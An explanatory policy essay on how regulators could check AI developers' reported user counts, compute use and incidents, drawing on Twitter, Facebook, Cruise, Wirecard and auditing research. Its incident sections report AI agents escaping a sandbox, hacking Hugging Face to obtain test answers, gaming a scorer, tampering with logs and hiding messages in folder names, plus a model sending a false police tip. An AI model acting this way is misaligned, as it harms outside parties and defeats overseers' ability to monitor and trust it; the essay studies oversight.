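Twitter reported "monetizable daily active users", roughly the accounts that logged in on a given day through a product that could show ads. In March 2019 it began letting people link several accounts and switch between them. From then until the end of 2021, when somebody used their main account, Twitter mistakenly counted all the linked accounts as active too. It disclosed the error in April 2022 with its quarterly results, days after agreeing to sell itself to Elon Musk, and cut its figure for the last quarter of 2021 from 217 million to 214.7 million.

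The correction was about 1 per cent, and no outside estimate of Twitter's audience was precise enough to reveal an error of that size. Finding it required looking at how the software treated linked accounts. Twitter restated its figures only as far back as late 2020, because it no longer had the earlier data. In 2017 it had admitted a different mistake. Its monthly user figures since 2014 had included some users of other companies' apps that relied on Twitter's software for logging in.

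Facebook's error was much larger. It told advertisers the average time people spent watching a video, which it defined as total viewing time divided by the number of people who played the video. In practice it divided by only the number who had watched for at least three seconds. If 40 people out of 100 leave after one second and the other 60 watch for ten seconds, the total is 640 seconds and the average is 6.4 seconds. Facebook's method gives 10.7 seconds, which is 67 per cent too high.

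In August 2016, Facebook posted a notice on a help page for advertisers about a mistake in its figure for average viewing time. The advertising group Publicis asked for details and learned that Facebook had probably overstated the figure by 60 to 80 per cent for two years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in September, and advertisers sued. The advertisers obtained internal documents and then alleged that the overstatement was between 150 and 900 per cent and that Facebook had known about it for more than a year before disclosing it. Facebook denied the claims and agreed in 2019 to pay $40 million to settle, so no court ruled on them.

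In both cases the company found the error and announced it first. Publicis could press Facebook for details because its clients were spending money based on the figure, and the lawsuit gave advertisers access to documents they would not otherwise have seen. Most readers of an AI company's user count have neither that kind of leverage nor access to such documents.

### Recounting users from the logs

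The developer first needs to fix a written definition of a user before the reporting period begins. It should state what a user has to do (open the app, or send a request), over which days and in which products, and whether agents and logged-out visitors count. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to define such measures, explain how they calculate them and disclose any change of method. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in July 2026, according to Herald Business, so it may soon have to make these disclosures to its investors.

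Facebook's definition was sound, but its software didn't follow it. A checker therefore has to use an independently written program to recompute the figure from raw logs, which record the time and account of each request. This would have exposed Facebook's division by the wrong number. It would have caught Twitter's error only if the logs distinguished accounts people opened from accounts the software had marked as active. The checker should also create a few test accounts, use them in known ways and see how the company counts them. A regulator would have to require developers to keep the logs for several years, although privacy law will limit how long they can hold personal details.

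**Removing duplicates.** To estimate how many people hold a developer's accounts, the checker looks for accounts that share a telephone number, payment card or device. This matching may count a family with one computer as a single person, or somebody with separate work and personal accounts as two. If one in ten of 1.2 billion accounts were a second account, the number of people would be 1.08 billion. Developers can't link everybody, especially visitors who never log in, so an honest report would give an exact figure for accounts and a range for people. The checker can work inside the company's systems and take away only the totals.

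**Outside panels.** Research firms estimate audiences from a sample of people or devices and scale up the result. Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* reports that one such firm, Sensor Tower, put ChatGPT at a billion monthly users in May 2026. That is roughly consistent with OpenAI's claim of 900 million weekly users in February, and makes it unlikely that the company was exaggerating twofold. But PYMNTS describes the estimate as covering app users, so it may leave out people who use only the website. A random panel of 10,000 people, 20 per cent of them users, has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, or 40 million people in a population of five billion. Real panels aren't random and tend to miss some countries and workplaces, so the true margin is wider.

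Payment records can help check subscriber counts, because banks and card companies keep their own records and a company has little reason to pay for thousands of fake subscriptions. If 50 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, the company should receive about $1 billion a month. OpenAI has reported just over 50 million subscribers and 900 million weekly users, so payments could confirm only about one in eighteen of those users. For business subscriptions, the checker can compare invoices with log-ins to see how many of the paid seats are used.

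In the American advertising industry, the Media Rating Council already does much of this. Its members are broadcasters, advertisers and agencies, and it grew out of congressional hearings on television ratings in the 1960s. A company that wants accreditation discloses its methods and pays an outside accounting firm to audit it. The firm tests whether the company follows those methods and the council's standards, which include rules for filtering out automated traffic. A committee of members reads the confidential audit report, and the council decides whether to accredit. The council accredits particular measurements, not the company as a whole, and has them audited again each year.

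Facebook agreed to such an audit in 2017, after its viewing-time error became public. Accreditation is voluntary, and companies mostly seek it because advertisers want it. AI developers may soon face the same pressure from advertisers, since OpenAI has begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT. The pressure would be weaker on Anthropic, whose customers are mostly businesses that can check their own bills.

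### Could the chips have served that many tokens?

Developers also report usage in tokens, and a regulator can use the compute formulas to test whether a claim is physically possible. Pichai wrote that Google's models process more than 16 billion tokens a minute, or about 7 × 10^14 a month, for customers who connect their own software to them. OpenAI has reported more than 15 billion a minute for the same kind of use, which excludes conversations in ChatGPT.

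A developer might claim to process 10^15 tokens a month with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. At about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, this would take 2 × 10^26 operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 30 per cent utilisation, performs about 7.8 × 10^20 operations in 30 days, so the developer would need about 257,000 chips. If they were H100s, they and their supporting computer equipment would draw roughly 310 megawatts, enough to show up in electricity records and satellite images.

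The answer depends on several assumptions that outsiders can't confirm:

- **Utilisation.** A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip may spend most of that time fetching parameters from memory. At 10 per cent utilisation the developer would need about 770,000 chips.
- **Model size.** Developers send many requests to smaller models. With 20 billion active parameters, about 51,000 chips would be enough.
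- **Stored work.** When customers send the same long document repeatedly, the developer can save the intermediate results and reuse them. If it counts those tokens anyway and they make up 80 per cent of the total, the 257,000 chips again fall to about 51,000.

A small model combined with heavy reuse would reduce the number to about 10,000. Very long texts increase it because attention requires extra computation, while lower-precision arithmetic reduces it.

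The range is so wide that the check can reject only extreme claims. A developer with access to 5,000 such chips would need to explain a report of 10^15 tokens a month. A developer with 257,000 chips that reported only 10^14 might be hiding usage, or it might be using the rest of its chips to train models. Chip shortages make spare capacity less likely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to serve them. A regulator could narrow the range considerably by asking for token counts by model, with reused tokens counted separately.

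Even then, the check would do little to verify the number of people using a model. If 1.2 billion people each used 20,000 tokens a week, the monthly total would be about 10^14 tokens, and the same 100-billion-parameter model would need about 26,000 chips. For 900 million people, it would need about 20,000. That difference of about 6,000 chips is far smaller than the uncertainty from utilisation alone, and a modest change in the number of tokens each person uses could change the chip count by as much.

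## How can a regulator find incidents that were not reported?

A regulator can test a compute total or user count that a developer reports, but to find an unreported incident, it has to start from evidence outside the developer's reports. The evidence it needs depends on why the report is missing. The developer may have hidden the incident, decided that the law didn't cover it, or never noticed it.

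Even a developer that wants to report everything can be months late. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). If Anthropic had drawn up an honest list of its incidents in August, the list would have omitted this one.

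In another case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. A ten-day delay would be within California's 15-day limit but more than three times the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow for incidents their laws cover.

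### The legal definition and the Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, using four categories listed in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025). A breach in July 2026 shows how narrow these categories are.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and ran the models as agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

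| Critical safety incident | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters without permission, and death or bodily injury results | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results | No, because nobody was hurt |
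| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say the fourth category arguably didn't apply either. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evaluation exception probably didn't excuse OpenAI from reporting, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths.

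There is a reasonable case that the law covered the hack. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. Later evidence that they had tried to tamper with logs also makes deception easier to argue. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. With a definition this narrow, the state can't tell whether it has received few reports because companies are withholding them or because almost nothing qualifies.

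Arnold and Llerena's strongest objection is that the definition of a reportable incident is circular. A developer must report an incident only if it involved deception and showed increased risk, but officials often need the report, and much more information, to determine whether it did. New York and Illinois will have the same problem when their laws take effect. Europe's rules seem to have worked better, since OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. However, the European rules don't require an independent investigation.

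### What outside investigators learned

OpenAI voluntarily let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They state that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

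They found a much larger event than OpenAI's first announcement suggested. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt's summary adds that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the cheats, partly by tampering with logs.

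The agents communicated through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI had provided for installing programs. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, agents began leaving notes there during training runs in May, and by late May had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the system offline and rebuilt it in early July. On 8 July the agents started hiding messages in its folder names. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active.

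The investigators could not establish how well OpenAI handled any of this. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May but limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were, how far its security failed, or how well it investigated and fixed the problems. They also couldn't run new tests on the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it contains little about what OpenAI knew in May. A regulator would need the May records to judge whether the company should have reported something earlier.

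The investigation, or at least the publicity around the breach, also led to the public learning of incidents at other developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that these developers searched their own records and found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. No state had a report of these incidents.

### Cruise and Tesla

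American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and one of those companies left out the most important fact.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing further serious injuries. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, because the car had recorded it.

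Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within a day and file an update after ten days. Both reports described the collision but did not mention the dragging. In meetings, Cruise relied on the video to show officials what had happened, but it had connection problems when it tried to play the video, and staff did not point out what happened after the car first stopped.

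California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended at that first stop, but Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full recording and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

A year later, in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision of its reporting. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

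Every statement in a crash report like Cruise's could be true, so checking the statements would not reveal what the report left out. The full video revealed the omission, but the California department knew to ask for it only because two agencies had compared what they had seen. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's own network, there is no injured pedestrian, ambulance crew or second agency to contradict the developer's account.

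In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit after noticing that Tesla had reported many crashes several months after they happened. For most of them, the rules had required a report within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to learn the cause and extent of the delays, whether the reports were complete, and whether there were crashes Tesla still hadn't reported.

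NHTSA could see the delays because each report included the date of the crash. California's form for AI incidents has a field for the date of the incident, but not for the date the developer discovered it. An official who receives a report in October about an incident in July can't tell whether the developer was slow to notice it or slow to report it. Adding a field for the discovery date would be an easy improvement.

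### Where to look for missing incidents

**Victims and the public** can tell a regulator about incidents that developers did not report. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July breach before OpenAI did. California already accepts incident reports from the public as well as from companies (Governor of California, 2025). In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied reporting in nine American industries and found that wide coverage matters most when knowledge of incidents is scattered. For example, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and hospitals all report pesticide injuries to the authorities, because no single group sees most of them.

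This works only if people realise that an AI system was involved. Between May and August 2026, another Anthropic model, which was meant to fill in a practice form, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website. A clerk who saw one would probably have assumed that a person had given up halfway. Even Hugging Face, which knew that an AI agent had attacked it, did not say whose agent it was. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to the companies that run them, which would let a regulator link a victim's complaint to the right developer.

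A regulator can investigate an old incident only if the logs survive. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. By then, a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none left from the incident. California requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, but the rule doesn't cover logs of what the models did. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve.

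The logs also have to be out of the models' reach, given what the agents did in July. In guidance published in October 2026, three federal agencies asked developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and write a report afterwards, according to Hoefer. The guidance is voluntary.

An inspector could pick test runs at random and read their logs, but serious incidents may be too rare for this to work well. If one run in 10,000 contains an incident, the inspector would need to check about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Software would have to do most of the reading, as it did in METR's investigation. Starting with security alerts and internal complaints is quicker, but they lead only to events that a person or an automated system had already flagged.

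The inspector could estimate what share of incidents the alerts miss by staging harmless escapes without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 15 out of 20, it would probably be missing about a quarter of similar events, though so few tests leave a wide margin of error. Arnold and Llerena argue that agencies need investigative powers, which California's emergency office lacks, because officials often won't know which details matter until after a serious event.

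**Near misses.** The October guidance defines a control incident as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Either definition would probably have covered the events of May, when OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other notes and finding a way onto the internet. A mandatory report then would have given officials about six weeks' warning before the attack on Hugging Face. The main drawback is that a small state office could easily receive more reports than it can read. The Decoder reports that METR alone has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and near misses are presumably much more common.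 It would therefore make sense to collect most near misses on a short standard form every few months.

All these methods depend on a company running the model and keeping records. Matias and Zhang point out that people can download capable models and run them on their own computers. They add that University of Toronto researchers have shown that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a downloaded model has no logs of what it does, so a regulator may have only victims' reports.

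### Estimating how many incidents nobody reported

A regulator with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish there are. They mark the fish from one catch, release them and count how many marked fish are in the next catch.

Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders report 30, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. Developers have therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents that outsiders know about, or 40 per cent. If they report the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports are 40 per cent of the total, which must be 100:

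Total incidents ≈ developer reports × outside reports ÷ incidents on both lists = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so if the estimated total of 100 is right, nobody reported the other 42. With only 12 matches, the estimate could be off by chance alone, and the true total could be from about 65 to 130.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This is probably false for AI incidents. Outsiders mostly notice incidents that have effects outside the company, and developers are also more likely to report those incidents because they know the public may find out anyway.

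Suppose 50 incidents affected people outside the company. Outsiders reported 30 of them and developers reported 20, and 12 incidents were on both lists. Developers also reported 20 incidents that stayed inside their own networks. If developers report 40 per cent of internal incidents, as they did of the external ones, there were 50 internal incidents and the estimate of 100 is right. If they report only 10 per cent, the regulator would see the same lists, but there were 200 internal incidents and the true total is 250.

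An incident's appearance on one list can also cause it to be added to the other. If a developer filed four of the 12 shared reports only because the incidents had already been in the news, those reports distort the estimate. Had it not filed those four, the lists would have held 36 and 30 incidents with eight in common, and the estimate would have been 135. Both effects make the estimate too low. If outsiders don't bother to report incidents that the developer has already announced, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises instead.

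Failing to match reports of the same incident also raises the estimate. If officials missed three such matches, they would count nine and estimate 133 incidents. California's form collects so little detail that such mistakes would be easy to make.

Random inspections would give the regulator a better second list. If inspectors choose runs at random, an incident's chance of appearing in their sample doesn't depend on whether the developer reported it, and internal incidents are as likely to appear as public ones. The estimate would still miss any incident the developer kept out of the logs.

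California's annual summary, due from 2027, will cover reports from both developers and the public, according to LAist. Those reports could supply the two lists, but officials would first need to apply the same definition of an incident to both. Under the present definition, there may also be too few incidents to compare. If no incident appears on both lists, the formula divides by zero, and if only one or two do, the estimate is nearly useless.

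### Do wider duties discourage companies from looking?

Two developers might each have 50 incidents a year. One monitors its models closely and finds 40, the other finds ten, and both report everything they find. Both have obeyed a law that requires them to report what they discover, but the careless company appears four times safer. A broader definition of an incident makes this worse, because each extra category adds to the reports that the careful company has to file.

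Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what its assessments reveal, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company gains by assessing less. They therefore propose minimum requirements for assessments. California law comes close to this. It requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, and to follow that framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it can promise very little monitoring. A regulator could instead require each company to state what share of its agents' activity it monitors, and read the incident count alongside that share.

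Lawyers may also advise a company to say as little as possible. As Hoefer notes, a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to prove. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems can be used both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. Aviation separates the two functions by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system for the agency that does. NASA can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. GovAI proposes testing a similar safe harbour for AI developers that report early and candidly.

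Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI. Thousands of pilots could have filed a given report about a runway, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual incident may be enough to identify the company. Protection from penalties is more practical, but it would have to exclude companies that knowingly conceal something, or a company like Cruise could file a partial report and still be protected. It also shouldn't prevent a regulator from using evidence that it finds independently.

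California may soon widen its rules. On 18 November 2026 the governor released a group of experts' recommendations for legislation. They would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and that existing whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on the recommendations in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

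The shorter deadline would help less than it seems. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so shortening it would not have reduced the two months that Anthropic took to notice the false police tip. It would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach either, unless the legislature also changed the definition. Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reporting for the most severe events. For the rest, companies could deal with the incident before writing a full account, and send a simple notice in the meantime if necessary. Independent testing during training could do more to uncover incidents, because the testers might see an agent break out before the developer had decided whether the law required a report.

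## What do financial statement audits show about outside checking?

Listed companies write their own accounts, and investors rely on outside auditors to check them. These audits work best on amounts that someone else, such as a bank, also records. They are much weaker at finding what a company has left out or deliberately disguised. One study suggests that about two-thirds of fraud at large American companies normally goes undetected, even though all of them have auditors.

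### From the company's claims to the auditor's opinion

Managers prepare the accounts, and each number in them implies several claims. A company that reports $10 million owed by customers is claiming that the customers exist, that they owe the money and will probably pay it, and that the total leaves nobody out. The auditor decides which claims are most likely to be wrong and plans tests for them.

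The auditor usually looks first at internal controls, the company's own safeguards against error and fraud. For example, a company may require a second employee to approve every large payment. The auditor checks a sample of these payments for the approvals. If the controls have worked, the auditor can do fewer direct tests of the amounts.

In the direct tests, auditors compare entries with contracts, invoices and delivery records, and write to banks and customers to confirm balances. They examine the largest items individually and sample the rest. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who checks 50 entries out of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. The sample is a twentieth of the entries, so the auditor projects a total overstatement of $60,000. The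 auditor then compares this with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the account could contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, the auditor could not accept the balance as it stood.

When the documents behind a sampled entry are missing, the auditor has to consider whether the account would still pass if that entry were wrong, and look for other evidence if it wouldn't. AI regulators could treat deleted logs the same way, so that developers wouldn't benefit from deleting them.

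An auditor's opinion on the accounts offers reasonable assurance but no guarantee. The PCAOB accepts some uncertainty because examining every entry would usually take more time and money than the remaining risk justifies.

### The risk model

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. Textbooks usually write it as a product:

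Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or catch the error. Detection risk, the only one of the three that the auditor can change, is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5 per cent, assumes that an error is certain without controls, and judges that the controls would miss half of such errors:

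0.05 = 1 × 0.5 × detection risk, so detection risk = 0.10

The auditor's tests can therefore have at most a 10 per cent chance of missing a material error. Under the sampling rule used earlier for chips, 45 randomly chosen items would be enough if one item in 20 were wrong. If the controls were worthless, control risk would be 1, so detection risk would have to fall to 5 per cent and the auditor would need 59 items.

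An AI developer's controls would matter in the same way. Software that automatically logs every job on the chips, in a form engineers can't edit, would reduce control risk much more than a spreadsheet that somebody fills in at the end of the month.

The formula is less precise than it looks because its percentages are the auditor's judgements. The PCAOB standard contains no formula or target, only a requirement to reduce audit risk to an "appropriately low level". Multiplying the risks is particularly misleading when managers commit fraud, because they can often order staff to bypass the controls. Control risk may then be close to 1 when inherent risk is highest. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns auditors against concentrating on honest errors and overlooking signs of fraud. An auditor checking a compute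 total just below a legal threshold would be wise to set both inherent risk and control risk at 1.

### Which list the auditor starts from

An auditor who picks entries from a company's ledger and traces them to the evidence can find sales that never happened or amounts that are too high. This test can't find a sale that the company left out, because there is no entry to pick. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from a list that should include the missing items and check whether each item on it appears in the ledger. The PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, and from payments made after year-end to find unrecorded debts.

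The same applies to compute logs. Suppose a developer declares 200 training jobs that add up to 0.9 × 10^26 operations, and omits one more that used 0.2 × 10^26. An auditor could check all 200 jobs and find every one correct, although the true total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the American threshold of 10^26.

An auditor who started from the chips would pick hours of chip time at random and check which declared job each chip was running. If the undeclared job took 18 per cent of the time, 15 picks would have a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. The auditor would still need a full list of chips, from sales records or a physical count, and evidence of what each one was doing.

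The list a checker should start from depends on whether the company wants the figure to be high or low. Companies usually want user numbers to be high, so the checker should start from the accounts the company counted and trace each one to real activity. They usually want incident numbers to be low, so the checker should start from complaints, security alerts and raw logs.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

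Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the index of the country's largest listed companies, in 2018. It claimed to have €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its total assets. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, refused to approve its 2019 financial statements because it could not confirm that the money existed. The two Philippine banks that supposedly held it said Wirecard was not their customer and the documents were false. Within a week, Wirecard admitted the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency.

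EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large sums Wirecard claimed to keep there. Instead, it had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee who supposedly managed the accounts. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it.

Auditors are supposed to control the whole exchange with the bank. They find the bank's address independently and send the request themselves, and the bank replies directly to them. If the company or its trustee carries the message in either direction, it can change the answer or invent one.

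A cloud invoice that an AI developer forwards to a regulator has the same weakness as Wirecard's screenshots. The Joint Research Centre study would let developers submit usage data themselves, but the data would be much better evidence if the cloud company sent it directly to the regulator. It is safer to let the developer forward a report signed by a chip, because any change would invalidate the signature.

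Even a direct confirmation covers only the accounts the auditor knows about. As the PCAOB points out, asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's ledger won't reveal unrecorded ones. A regulator that contacted only the cloud companies on a developer's list would miss a cluster rented from another company. The regulator could instead ask all large cloud companies whether they had rented chips to the developer or its affiliates.

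### How much fraud goes undetected?

Three economists used the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected, which can't be counted directly. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001, when one of its clients, the energy company Enron, collapsed in an accounting scandal. Andersen soon collapsed too, and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for problems at these companies, as did journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

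*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counts only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Andersen's collapse was unexpected, so it couldn't have influenced companies' earlier decisions to commit fraud.

They assumed that both groups had committed fraud equally often, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former Andersen clients. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then:

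Share detected = rate found at other companies ÷ rate found at former Andersen clients

The published results imply that auditors helped to expose seven frauds among the former Andersen clients and 14 among the others. The rates are 2 per cent and 0.58 per cent, so the share detected is about 29 per cent. Counting companies that had to correct their accounts for more than clerical mistakes, there were 51 among the former Andersen clients and 117 among the others, which gives a share of 34 per cent. Combining the two measures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that one-third of fraud is detected (95 per cent confidence interval: 24 to 45 per cent).

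The exact fraction is uncertain because the fraud cases are few and the more numerous corrections weren't all fraud. Two other measures, SEC enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits, gave 52 and 47 per cent. The economists give these less weight because the extra scrutiny was less likely to expose every such case.

The economists found no sign that Andersen simply had more dishonest clients. In 1998 to 2000, its clients did no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct. The economists repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. If the scrutiny after Enron missed some fraud at the former Andersen clients, the true share detected would be lower than a third.

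From these results, they estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The estimate is based on alleged frauds, because the companies settled before a court could rule on whether anyone had intended to deceive.

The one-third estimate counts fraud that anyone detected, so it doesn't measure how well auditors perform alone. An earlier study by the same economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), examined frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on auditors, investors or the SEC. Wirecard fits that pattern. The Financial Times, helped by a former company lawyer, had published allegations about its accounts well over a year before EY refused to sign.

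The Hugging Face breach had a similar effect to Andersen's collapse, but on a much smaller scale. Other AI developers searched their records and found incidents they had missed. But there are far too few frontier developers to repeat a comparison that needed 2,757 companies.

### Who checks the auditors?

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects a selection of audits at the largest audit firms every year, and at smaller firms at least once every three years. Its most widely quoted statistic is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

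The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80 per cent of the American stock market by value. Their combined deficiency rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The rate rose to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a rate of 8 per cent for 2025.

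Other auditors do worse. The next two largest firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 39 per cent of audits across all the firms it inspected in 2024, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported a rate of 66 per cent for audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

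These rates don't measure how often company accounts are wrong, because an auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be correct. The rate for all audits is also probably lower, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects for their apparent risk. The Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, notes in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings concern firms' compliance with professional standards and are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

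The fall to 8 per cent is disputed. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, calculates that so large an improvement had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening by luck. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent. He notes that the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced most of its board, and suspects that the board or the SEC removed some findings before publication.

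Kramer admits that this is speculation. The PCAOB carried out the inspections before its new chair took office in February 2026, although the board approved the reports afterwards. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Ho and Flook. The Big Four's rate was 12 per cent as recently as 2020, so 8 per cent is not far from past results. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators in other countries found slightly more problems in 2025, which makes a sudden improvement by the same global networks in the United States harder to explain.

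The law keeps draft findings and firms' objections confidential, so outsiders can't settle the argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. It could publish how many findings it dropped between draft and final reports without revealing a developer's secrets. It could also inspect every audit of a frontier developer, because there would be few each year.

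### Double entry, counterparties and standards

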